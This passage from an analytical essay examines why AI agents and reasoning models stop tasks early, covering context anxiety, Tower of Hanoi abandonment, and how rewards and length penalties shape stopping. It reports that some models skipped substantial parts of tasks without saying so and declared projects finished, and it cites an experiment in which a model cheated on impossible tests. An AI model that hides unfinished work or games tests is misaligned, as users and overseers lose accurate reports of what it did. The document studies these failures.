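| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that agents learn to stop too soon from short sessions and to go on too long from very long ones. When the task was to write a program that collects data from a web page, the 4,000-token version never recovered after seeing the bug in its program. Only some of these failures look like early stops. In those attempts, it dismissed the faulty behaviour as acceptable, while in others it used up its remaining budget on an unrelated error.

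The 16,000-token version had the opposite problem. On the same task, it sometimes had a working program and broke it while trying to fix a small formatting flaw. On a task in the text editor Vim, it succeeded in three of eight attempts, averaging 23.1 steps, while the 8,000-token version succeeded in five, averaging 13.0.

It is less clear that the shorter versions had learned to stop. Their training sessions were cut short, whereas Bai and colleagues removed long answers entirely. In the earlier example, where half of the answers end at 400 words and half at 1,500, cutting everything at 500 words leaves the chance of stopping at 400 words at 50%, because half of the training answers still continue past that point. The model gets no evidence about what happens after 500 words. About two thirds of the agent sessions ran past 8,000 tokens, so the 8,000-token version was not trained on how most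 of them ended. Its weaker results may come from a lack of practice at late repairs instead of a habit of quitting. A closer match to the *LongWriter* experiment would be to remove whole long sessions and then count how often the agent quits with work left.

Some developers already train on much longer examples. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes instruction tuning with sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, including complete agent sessions. A shortage of long examples is a less likely cause of early stops in models tuned on such sessions.

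### Examples written by other models

The DeepSeek sessions show one difficulty in separating imitation from reward. Developers often have one model write the examples for another, and the second model learns to stop where the first one did. Bai and colleagues suggested that many training sets had inherited their short answers this way. They argued that model-written examples could not break the ceiling because the model that wrote them had the same limit. Their argument applies only to answers written in one go, since their method and Quan and colleagues' both got around the ceiling by writing in pieces.

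If reward taught the first model to be brief, the second could pick up the habit without receiving any reward. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) describes one way the first model could learn it. In preference training, a model learns from pairs or groups of better and worse answers. Some methods score an answer by its average log-probability per token, so that length alone does not decide the score, and train the model to lower the scores of worse answers. Models tend to be less certain per token in short texts than in long ones, so ending a poor answer early lowers its score. The model can therefore satisfy the training objective without learning what was wrong with the answer. *REFA* counters this with a penalty on ending early. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues tested whether a second model would inherit the habit.

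The way developers select model-written sessions could add to the effect. For *Fisher-R1* (2026), an agent that tests statistical hypotheses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4,611 example sessions and the developers kept 3,851. Their filter checked the format, the conclusion and any reported p-value. A session that skipped a useful check but reached the right answer could pass, and the new model would learn to stop at the same point. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), on coding agents, makes short sessions an explicit goal, partly to save computing costs, and acknowledges that this conflicts with careful exploration.

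Developers can also replace the first model's endings with better ones. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026), on an agent that writes research reports, states that current models "cannot reliably determine when to stop". The agent's developers made a large Qwen model expand each report up to 12 times, scored every version and ended the example session at the highest-scoring one. They then used 1,200 of these sessions for instruction tuning, so the new agent learned by imitating endings that a reward score had chosen. Comparing the agent only before and after its later reinforcement learning would miss the score's influence.

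## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the end of the context window

Cognition reported unfinished tasks in September 2025, after it rebuilt Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model stopped early under one stated limit but carried on with the same kind of work under another, and short training examples can't explain that difference.

Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen that kept track of its own context window. As the window filled, the model began to summarize its progress, take shortcuts and settle on fixes more quickly so that it could finish tasks.

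The model's estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise and consistently too low. Underestimating makes early stops more likely. If a model wraps up when it thinks it has 20,000 tokens left but actually has 60,000, it stops 40,000 tokens too soon. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context* that models that voiced worry about running out of context while solving puzzles made a related error by overestimating how many tokens the work took.

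Cognition first used reminders in the prompt to keep the model from wrapping up early. Reminders at the start were not enough, so Cognition had to repeat them at the end.

### How the model learns its remaining budget

Anthropic calls the feature behind this behaviour "context awareness". Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that the model receives a message at the start of a conversation with the size of its window, such as 200,000 tokens. After each tool call, it receives an update, such as 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 left. Anthropic compares a model without this information to a cooking show contestant without a clock.

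Anthropic meant context awareness to have the opposite effect from the one Cognition saw. In its notes on the Claude 4.5 models, it wrote that the feature "helps prevent premature task abandonment". But in its prompting guide from the same period, it warned that Claude may "naturally try to wrap up work" near the context limit. It advised developers whose harness compacts the context to tell the model so, and its sample prompt included the line "do not stop tasks early due to token budget concerns".

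The low estimates are odd, given that the correct figure appears in the conversation. Cognition gives no explanation for them. The updates come only after tool calls, so the model may have to guess in between, but that wouldn't obviously make it guess low every time.

### The larger window as an experiment

Cognition's workaround, a one-million-token window with use capped at 200,000, works as an experiment because it changes the budget messages and leaves almost everything else alone:

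| Tokens used so far | Stated remainder, 200,000 window | Stated remainder, 1,000,000 window |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 150,000 | 950,000 |
| 150,000 | 50,000 | 850,000 |
| 190,000 | 10,000 | 810,000 |

At 190,000 tokens, a session could contain the same text under either setting, and the cap would leave the same amount of room. Only the stated amount of remaining room would differ. If the model hurries to finish under the first setting but works normally under the second, the trigger must be the model's estimate of its limit, rather than the amount of text or the true limit.

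Cognition described this practical fix in a blog post that doesn't report the number of sessions or the rate of unfinished tasks before and after. The post also doesn't mention the budget messages, which are the most likely way that information about the larger window reached the model. A different model is unlikely to explain the change, because developers request Sonnet 4.5 by the same name for both window sizes and turn on the larger one with an extra setting.

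A small user test supports the point about the amount of text. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* tested Sonnet 4.5 on five short tasks, such as fixing three bugs or renaming functions across 13 files. Adding about 150,000 tokens of unrelated text before the task did not lower the share of correct answers. However, each task needed only one reply, so the results provide little evidence about when an agent ends a long job.

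### Why compaction was not enough

Anthropic's engineers ran into the same behaviour when they had Claude build complete applications over several hours. Anthropic found that compaction, which keeps a single session going, did not give good results on long tasks by itself because Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety was too strong. Context resets, which start again in an empty window, became essential, but they used extra tokens, added delay and made the harness more complicated.

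Anthropic's explanation is that compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate, so the anxiety can persist. Timing may also matter, because compaction happens when the window is nearly full and can only help a run that is still going. If a model had a 20% chance of wrapping up each time it neared the limit, a job that needed five compactions would get through all of them only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

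The success of resets doesn't prove that the clean slate helped. In the same harness, one agent broke the project into a list of tasks, and a coding agent then worked on one feature at a time before handing over. Smaller tasks are less likely to approach the context limit. Ending a session early may also have done less damage because another session followed. Anthropic doesn't report a test that separates these effects.

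### Summaries that make unfinished work look finished

Both methods depend on a summary, and a bad summary can cause an early stop in a model that has no tendency to quit. Suppose a user asks for an online shop with eight features, including refunds. If the summary describes the job as "build a shop with a catalogue, basket and checkout", the model may build those three things well and stop, because the summary left out refunds and the other features.

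Cognition saw the first half of this problem in Sonnet 4.5. The model often wrote notes for itself without prompting, particularly near the end of its context window, and sometimes left out important details when it paraphrased the task. When Cognition relied on these notes instead of its own memory system, performance fell. The model could not look for the missing details because nothing in the notes showed that they were missing. Sometimes it used more tokens on summaries than on solving the task.

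A summary can also describe part of a project as if it were the whole. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a set of notes on Anthropic's engineering work, lists among the common failures a later session that finds existing progress and wrongly declares the entire project finished. This failure is especially likely after a context reset, since the new session starts with little besides the handoff and the files.

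One remedy is to record unfinished work as carefully as finished work. Anthropic's prompting guide recommends a structured file of tests, and its sample file lists 200 tests, of which 150 pass, 25 fail and 25 have not started. A new session that reads this file is unlikely to think the project is complete. Another remedy is to keep the full record outside the context window. Anthropic's later Managed Agents service logs every event in a session, so the agent can go back to the original request after a summary has replaced it.

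These failures make it harder to interpret Anthropic's finding about compaction. A run that stopped early after compaction could have stopped because of the limit or because of what the summary left out. Reading the summaries of such runs would help distinguish the two causes.

### The disagreement over Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 two months after Sonnet 4.5, and its engineers found that the new model "largely removed" the behaviour. Elsewhere, Anthropic described the behaviour as "gone". The engineers dropped the resets and ran each agent as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

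Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who used the same model heavily, disagrees. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he reports that Opus 4.5 often stopped right before it ran out of context, with parts of the task undone. He saw this on large, loosely specified tasks, including in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with its default settings. In one small research project, he asked the model to work on its own and be thorough in reproducing a published experiment and trying some variations. It often skipped substantial parts and did not mention this in its report.

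Neither side published counts, and both could be right. The simplest explanation is that they used different standards. Anthropic's engineers compared Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5, and "largely removed" allows for some early stops. Greenblatt compared the model's work with what he had asked for.

Their tasks also differed. Anthropic's harness for Opus 4.5 turned a short request into a detailed specification, and in one case it divided 16 features among ten rounds of work. A second agent tested the application after each round, using 27 criteria in one of them. If the application fell short, the coding agent got a list of faults and another attempt, so stopping early would not have ended the project. Greenblatt's tasks were harder to check, and he found that the model tended to skip the parts where a failure to finish was least obvious.

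The checking mattered in Anthropic's comparison. A single Opus 4.5 agent working without this harness built a program for making video games that looked finished, but the games did not respond to the player. The agent may have missed a bug rather than decided to stop, and Anthropic does not connect the failure to the context limit.

A third possibility is that Opus 4.5 doesn't receive the budget messages. *Context windows*, a 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, lists context awareness for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but for no Opus model. The notes on the Claude 4.5 models did list two older Opus models, so Anthropic's lists are inconsistent. Without the messages, Opus 4.5 would lack the trigger that Cognition identified, which could explain why Anthropic's engineers saw the behaviour disappear. But then the endings that Greenblatt saw would need some other cue, such as the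 length of the session.

Stops near the limit may also need no cue, because some long tasks will end there by coincidence. Ruling this out would require a record of where every run ended. If the limit matters, the probability of stopping should rise between 180,000 and 200,000 tokens with a 200,000-token window, but not with a million-token window.

Greenblatt's experience with the next model, Opus 4.6, is a partial version of this comparison. Its early endings were less severe and tended to come at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens into a one-million-token window. The endings came later with the larger window, as we would expect if the limit matters, but still long before the window was full. Because the model also changed, we can't attribute the delay to the window alone.

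### Training that ends at the limit

Greenblatt suggests that the models learned this habit in reinforcement learning. Some training harnesses may have ended an attempt when the window was full, causing it to fail. A model trained this way would do better if it finished before the limit, and it might keep finishing early in harnesses that offer compaction. Greenblatt presents this as a guess that fits the behaviour, alongside others such as length penalties.

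The incentive to stop early depends on p, the chance that the model completes the work before the cutoff if it continues, and q, the chance that the grader accepts the work as it stands. If accepted work scores 1 and everything else scores 0, stopping scores higher on average when q is greater than p. Near the limit, p might be 20% and q 40%. Stopping then earns 0.4 on average and continuing earns 0.2, so training will make stopping more common. With compaction, p might rise to 70%, and continuing would score higher. A model trained mostly without compaction could still stop early, because it learned to do so when p was low.

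The calculation also shows that a hard cutoff alone is not enough to teach early stopping. If the grader rejected all incomplete work, q would be zero, and even a small chance of finishing would be worth taking. The explanation therefore requires graders that sometimes pass unfinished work. With a strict grader, a cutoff would reward speed, which could produce the quick fixes that Cognition saw but not the abandoned tasks.

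Some facts about Anthropic's products fit this account. Anthropic says it trained its context-aware models to use the budget information to persist in a task "until the very end". If attempts failed when they ran past the end of the budget, this training would reward a model for finishing just before it. Hard limits also used to be common in Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced that long conversations in its apps "no longer hit a wall", which implies that they once did. When Anthropic later offered compaction as a built-in service for developers, its list of supported models began with the 4.6 generation. We can't tell from this what the training harnesses did at the limit, because a company can train a model with compaction long before selling it as a service.

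Cognition also noticed that Sonnet 4.5 ran many tool calls in parallel early in a session and became more cautious as the context window filled. Cognition took this as a sign that training had taught the model how many tokens its tool calls would produce. If so, training shaped how the model responds to having less context left, though not necessarily when it stops.

### What human writing teaches about running out

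The habit could also come from pretraining. In human writing, people often hurry or wrap up when they are running out of time, money or space, as when a student with five minutes left in an exam writes a quick conclusion. A model that has learned this pattern might continue a message about its shrinking budget in the same way, even if no reward ever favoured stopping.

Some evidence supports part of this route. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with a given emotion, and used the stories to find patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts. In one Claude Code session, the pattern for "desperate" became active as the model wrote "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient", and the pattern for "happy" weakened. The patterns were largely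 similar in the base model, so the researchers conclude that most of this structure comes from pretraining, although later training changed how active each pattern was.

The "desperate" pattern can also change what the model does. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated on about 5% of attempts when they suppressed the pattern and about 70% when they amplified it. A low budget might therefore lead the model to take shortcuts by activating a concept it learned from human writing.

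But the experiment didn't measure early stopping, and cheating on an impossible test is different from not finishing work that can be done. In the session with 501,000 tokens, the model then wrote that it would continue with the remaining tasks. The researchers also didn't vary the budget, so a single example can't show how often a low budget activates the pattern.

The user test of Sonnet 4.5 is mild evidence against a simple version of this explanation. The author told the model that it had about 500 tokens left, but didn't enforce the limit. The model wrote shorter plans, but its answers were all correct, both with and without the warning. The warning was evidently not enough to make it leave these small tasks unfinished. It might still make the model stop early late in a long job, when more work remains and a summary would be a natural next step.

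Cognition's trouble with instructions doesn't settle the matter either. A habit strengthened by reward might well persist despite a reminder at the start of the prompt, but a model can also lose track of an early instruction after 150,000 tokens of other text. Either explanation would account equally well for why Cognition needed a second reminder at the end.

Both accounts could be true, since a model could learn from pretraining to wrap up when space runs short, and reward could then strengthen the habit. The window experiment can't separate them because the model had the same training under both settings. Comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 varies the training, but the models also differ in many other ways, and observers disagree about the result. The case identifies the model's estimate of its context limit as a trigger for stopping early, but it doesn't establish where the habit comes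 from.

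## Reasoning models that abandon the Tower of Hanoi

A model may also stop early because it misjudges how long the work will be. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a convenient test because anyone can calculate the exact length of its solution. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, sometimes give up on it with most of their output limit unused.

### How long a solution is

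The puzzle has three pegs, one of which holds a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, all the others have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again onto the largest. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves. One simple rule produces every move, so a bigger puzzle has a longer solution but is hardly more difficult to understand.

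Igbinedion and colleagues at MIT asked models to write one line per move, such as "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C". They estimate that each line takes about 13 tokens for most models and about 25 for Claude models, which divide text into tokens differently.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 13 per move | Tokens at 25 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 91 | 175 |
| 5 | 31 | 403 | 775 |
| 8 | 255 | 3,315 | 6,375 |
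| 10 | 1,023 | 13,299 | 25,575 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 53,235 | 102,375 |

The output limits were 60,000 tokens for DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, 64,000 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, 65,536 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 128,000 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Igbinedion and colleagues meant the 12-disk solution to fit within all of these limits, but by their own estimate it exceeds the limit for the two Claude models. A Claude model that declined to write it out was right about the limit, so its refusal doesn't count as stopping early. R1 would have had fewer than 7,000 tokens left for anything besides the moves. The 10-disk solution fit easily within every model's limit.

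### Did the models fail to reason or decline to write?

In June 2025, a group at Apple used the puzzle to argue that reasoning models have fundamental limits. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) allowed the models up to 64,000 tokens and found that accuracy collapsed at around eight or nine disks. Near that point the models began to reason less, although they had most of their tokens left. Critics replied that the models had simply declined to write out so many moves. An Alignment Forum post, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, describes a rerun in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote, from nine disks on, that the task needed too many tokens. It then gave the correct algorithm, followed by a wrong list of moves that it hadn't worked through. In *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Goedecke (2025) found that R1 called it "impossible" to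 generate all the moves for 10 disks by hand and looked for a shortcut instead.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) calculated that a 12-disk solution in Apple's shorter format would take about 41,000 tokens, so the models were stopping long before they had to. Several models could also write a short program that solved the puzzle for 15 disks. Lawsen had Claude write most of the reply, and The Decoder reported that he intended it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. The token calculation is correct, though, and easy to check.

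Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models' first wrong move came early, at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 for eight disks, whereas a model that had run out of tokens would have gone wrong at the end. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found no answers cut off in a rerun with up to eight disks. This is good evidence that token limits didn't force the models to stop, but it doesn't rule out that they gave up, because a list of moves written without working through the puzzle will also go wrong early. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the requested format, which would include such lists but exclude outright refusals.

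The length of the final answer may not be the only reason models reasoned less. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a model that worked through the puzzle in stages still used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too big for it.

A model that knows the algorithm may still make a mistake somewhere in thousands of steps. If each token has a 99.99% chance of being right, and the model never corrects a mistake, an answer of 10,000 tokens will be perfect about 37% of the time. At 53,000 tokens, that falls to about 0.5%. Giving up on 12 disks could therefore be sensible even for a model with enough room for the full answer.

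### Six models and 270 problems

Igbinedion and colleagues presented their study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They gave each of the six models 270 problems, for a total of 1,620 attempts, of which 1,585 remained after technical errors. The puzzles had 2 to 8, 10 or 12 disks, with 30 problems for each number. The main text gives the range as 2 to 12, which would make 330 problems, but an appendix explains that the researchers skipped 9 and 11 disks to save resources.

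Other figures in the appendix are harder to explain. It lists several scores of 98% and 99%, but a model that misses one of 30 problems scores about 97%. It also gives Sonnet 4.5 a score of 2% at 12 disks, which is less than one problem in 30, and a solution of that length shouldn't have fit within the model's limit. These errors are probably too small to account for the large differences between models, but the exact figures may not be reliable.

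To distinguish giving up from a lack of ability, the researchers used another language model to read each attempt's reasoning trace and count remarks that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. They classified failed attempts with such remarks as abandonment and other failed attempts as a lack of ability.

| Model | Abandonments as a share of failures | Accuracy at 8 disks | Accuracy at 10 disks |
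|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 41% | 8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 29% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 34% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 61% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 55% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 22% | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least accurate of the six models but had the lowest share of abandonments, so poor accuracy alone doesn't explain giving up. Sonnet 4.5 also had a low share, although Cognition saw it rushing to finish as its context window filled. Abandoning the puzzle and rushing to finish are both called "context anxiety", but a model can evidently do one without doing much of the other.

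Some of Sonnet 3.7's abandonments were justified. Its accuracy figures imply about 86 failures, including all 30 of the 12-disk problems, which it almost always refused. Without those 30, abandonments still make up about 60% of its failures, down from 73%, even though the solutions to the remaining problems would have fit comfortably.

The judge is a weaker part of the study. Pairs of the six judge models tested agreed on 78% of traces, and three people who labelled 50 traces agreed with one another only moderately. Measured against the human consensus, the combined judges wrongly flagged 21% of the traces without worry and missed 20% of those with it. The shares for Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 are lower than a 21% false-alarm rate alone would produce, so that rate must vary between models. This makes the low shares hard to interpret.

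The method also depends on what a model writes about the task. It would count a model as having given up if the model wrote that the solution was too long but still listed all 255 moves with one mistake, and as unable to solve the puzzle if it stopped halfway without comment.

### Misjudged length as a cause

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens the solution needs. The models' token estimates were 24% too high on average in attempts with expressed worry, and 19% too low in attempts without it. Attempts with expressed worry were also 15.3 percentage points less accurate, after adjusting for the average accuracy of each model and each number of disks. Those that succeeded used 54% more tokens.

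An error of 24% is too small to explain most cases of giving up. R1 would need about 3,300 tokens to write out an eight-disk solution. If its estimate were 4,100, it would still have more than 55,000 left, and the estimate would have to be about 18 times too high to exceed the limit. The error could matter at 12 disks, where it would raise the estimate from 53,000 tokens to 66,000, just above the limits of R1, Kimi and Gemini.

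The estimates also came too late to show what a model expected before it gave up. The researchers showed each model its finished answer and asked how many tokens it contained, not counting the reasoning. This tests how well a model counts the tokens in a text, not how well it predicts how many a task will take. A high estimate could even be a result of giving up rather than a cause. For example, a model might write the first 50 moves and then "the pattern continues". If it later counted the tokens of the full solution instead of the shortened one, its estimate would be too high.

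The loss of accuracy doesn't establish a cause either. An abandoned attempt earns no credit, so part of the 15.3-point loss may come from giving up. A model might also start to express worry because an attempt is already going badly.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to estimate their token use before attempting 500 real programming tasks. The models could inspect the code first, but all eight guessed too low, including Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved, so difficulty didn't simply make them quit. If coding agents stop early because they misjudge length, they probably aren't making the kind of overestimate that Igbinedion and colleagues describe.

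Experiments on the internal activity of smaller models give better evidence that an expected length can affect an answer. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear formula to predict an answer's length from a model's internal activity before the model had written anything. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B to count down from numbers up to 300, the prediction was off by about 5 tokens on average, compared with 150 for always guessing the median length. While the model solved school maths problems, they shifted its internal activity in the direction the formula associated with longer answers, and its answers grew longer. Shifting it the other way shortened them.

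This was an intervention, which the MIT study lacks. It also suggests that a model can contain fairly good information about length that its stated estimate doesn't reflect. But Merzouk and colleagues changed the length of short answers, and a shorter solution to a maths problem may be just as complete, so their result doesn't show that a high internal estimate makes a reasoning model abandon a long task.

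### Training models not to give up

Igbinedion and colleagues also tried to remove the habit from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They collected correct solutions from several stronger models and from GPT-OSS-20B itself, and discarded those whose reasoning expressed worry about length. They then trained the model to imitate the remaining reasoning traces, but not the final lists of moves. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles had odd numbers. They trained a control model on all the correct traces, including the discarded ones.

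| Disks | Worry rate before | Worry rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The worry rate fell by roughly half, but accuracy barely improved. At seven disks, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, which means the model solved two problems out of 30 instead of one. The trained model kept working for longer, and some of its failed attempts ran to 38,000 tokens. In most of the cases where the model had given up, it apparently couldn't have solved the puzzle anyway.

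At five disks, the control solved about 14 of 30 problems after training, down from 23 before, even though it was trained only on traces that led to correct answers. The worried traces may have made it give up more often, but the study doesn't report the control's worry rate, so it might have made more mistakes instead.

Training on the worry-free traces also helped somewhat on a second puzzle, which asks for the shortest path through a grid. On the smallest grids, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30%, but the control also reached 23.3%, so most of the gain came from learning from correct solutions in general. Six frontier models were also tested on this puzzle, and some expressed worry about length. The researchers estimated that the answer for the largest grid would take about 7,000 tokens, assuming that the model redraws the grid after every move. But their prompt asked only for the moves, which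 would take 24 short lines, so there was little reason to worry about fitting the answer into the output limit.

Imitation can thus weaken the habit of complaining about length, and perhaps strengthen it, but this doesn't show how models first learned it. Unlike the base model in the *LongWriter* experiment, GPT-OSS-20B had already completed its original training. New examples could weaken the habit whether it came from reward or imitation.

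The Alignment Forum post suggests how reward could have taught models to abandon the puzzle. Reinforcement learning often uses maths problems and coding tasks, and a model that tries to solve a coding task by carrying out the algorithm by hand will probably score badly. It could learn to avoid long manual work even without a length penalty. Models could also have learned this in pretraining, since people who explain the Tower of Hanoi usually show a few moves and then describe the rule. But all six models were presumably trained on many such explanations, so the gap between Gemini's 5% and Sonnet 3.7's 73% more likely comes from later training. Determining whether examples or rewards made the difference would require comparing checkpoints from the same model.

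## Training runs in which a changed reward changed when the model stops

In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating the effect of reward in an image-editing experiment. They trained one model twice from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and random seed, but changed the reward for stopping. The version that received a bonus for stopping on a correct image also learned to stop on wrong ones.

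### A bonus for stopping correctly

The model, BAGEL, can read and generate images. Given a request such as "a clock below a tv", it draws an image and writes a short assessment of it. It then either chooses EDIT and gives an instruction for changing the image, or chooses DONE and returns the image. It can make up to three edits. During training, an automatic checker gives an image a score of 1 if it meets the request and less than 0.5 if it doesn't.

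Both runs rewarded the score of the final image and each improvement along the way, and both penalized edits that made an image worse. They differed in what they paid for the decision itself:

| Decision | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| DONE on a wrong image | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| DONE on a correct image | 0 | bonus |
| EDIT on a wrong image | 0 | 0 |
| EDIT on a correct image | 0 | −0.5 |

After 500 training updates, the researchers tested both versions on GenEval, a set of 553 image requests. Accuracy was 82% for the first version and 79% for the second. In 112 of its 116 failures, the second version chose DONE when the image was wrong. It had at least one edit left each time, because DONE takes the place of an edit.

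The rewards explain why. Let c be the model's confidence that the current image is correct. In the first run, the average reward was −0.5 × (1 − c) for DONE and 0 for EDIT, so DONE matched EDIT only when the model was certain (c = 1). In the second run, with a bonus of b, the average reward was b × c − 0.5 × (1 − c) for DONE and −0.5 × c for EDIT. These are equal when c = 0.5 / (1 + b).

Fan and colleagues give the new break-even as 0.5, which matches a bonus of 0.5 if we ignore the penalty for editing a correct image. Counting that penalty lowers the break-even to one third. Either way, the model no longer had to be nearly certain that the image was correct to stop. This calculation includes only the rewards for the decision to stop or continue. An edit can also repair the image and raise its final score, so a model that is good at repairs has more reason to continue.

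The first reward's penalty applied only to DONE, so a model could avoid it by always using all three edits. The first version of the model did this, averaging 3.00 edits per request, compared with 1.65 before reinforcement learning. It spoiled about 9% of the images that were correct at the start. In one case, a further-trained version of this model drew four giraffes as requested, miscounted them as three, asked for another and ended up with five.

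The bonus affected how failures ended more than it affected their number. The gap of three percentage points is about 17 of the 553 images, so most of the 112 images would probably have stayed wrong under the first reward too. Extra edits don't help much unless the model is good at them. When Fan and colleagues took the model before any reinforcement learning and forced it to make all three edits, its accuracy stayed at 72%.

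A model may also accept a wrong image because it misreads it. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that had not gone through this training, accepted 67 of 163 wrong first images without editing them when the researchers had it judge them. The 112 wrong stops are therefore weak evidence about the effect of reward unless they are compared with the first run. That comparison is limited because there was only one run per reward. The second reward also changed both the bonus and the penalty for unnecessary edits, so we can't tell which had the larger effect.

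### How a length penalty moves the best stopping point

Developers who train reasoning models more often make stopping pay through a length penalty, because these models tend to write far more than they need. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a common form:

reward = 1 − g × length, if the answer is correct

reward = 0, if the answer is wrong

Here g is a small number that sets the cost of each token. Suppose that g is 0.0001 and that a model has reached an answer after 1,000 tokens, with a 60% chance of being right. If it goes on to 3,000 tokens to check its work, the chance rises to 70%. The average rewards are:

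- Stopping at 1,000 tokens: 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54
- Going on to 3,000 tokens: 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.49

Without the penalty, continuing would raise the model's expected reward. With the penalty, the chance of success would have to reach about 77% before the extra 2,000 tokens did so.

This penalty applies only to correct answers, so it matters most on tasks the model can already solve. Another 1,000 tokens lower the average reward by 0.09 if the model succeeds 90% of the time, but by only 0.01 if it succeeds 10% of the time. On a hard problem, going from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens might raise the chance of success from 5% to 10%. The average reward then rises from 0.045 to 0.07, so the reward favors continuing. If the model has no chance of success, its reward is zero wherever it stops, so the penalty doesn't encourage it to stop early.

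A widely used training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes this difference larger. It samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Two correct answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens get rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, which become +1 and −1. If g were ten times smaller, the rewards would be 0.99 and 0.97, which also become +1 and −1. So when every answer in the group is correct, length alone determines which answers training makes more likely, however small the penalty. If only the longer answer is correct, it gets +1 and the wrong one gets −1, so length has no influence.

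The formula therefore predicts a lot of shortening on easy tasks and less on hard ones, except when solutions are very long. With g at 0.0001, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens gets a reward of zero, and a longer one scores worse than a wrong answer. Peng and colleagues warn that a fixed penalty can discourage the long reasoning that hard problems need.

Some reinforcement learning discounts rewards, multiplying each one by a number slightly below 1 for every step before it arrives. This would have a similar effect. With a discount of 0.9999 per token, stopping in the example above would earn about 0.54 and continuing about 0.52. Discounting is unlikely to cause early stopping in practice, because nearly all training software for language models sets the discount to exactly 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026).

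### Shorter answers on easy and hard problems

Peng and colleagues trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on competition mathematics with and without a penalty of this form. They then tested it on four sets of problems, listed here from easiest to hardest:

| Test | Tokens, no penalty | Tokens, penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 1,921 | 421 | 85.1% | 76.1% |
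| MATH500 | 4,166 | 3,069 | 86.1% | 84.3% |
| AMC23 | 6,953 | 5,336 | 76.1% | 74.5% |
| AIME25 | 11,202 | 10,160 | 25.0% | 23.3% |

The results match the prediction. Answers became 78% shorter on the easiest problems and 9% shorter on the hardest. Accuracy also fell most on the easiest problems, by nine points, so the model had evidently cut working that it needed. The limit of 16,384 tokens left plenty of room for longer answers. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two runs also used different versions of the training algorithm.

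All the training questions came from the AMC and AIME competitions, yet the model shortened its answers most on school problems. The penalty can therefore shorten answers on tasks that the training did not include. It can also lower scores, including on hard problems. A second model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, lost ten points on GSM8K, where its answers shrank from 1,424 tokens to 224, and 3.3 points on AIME25.

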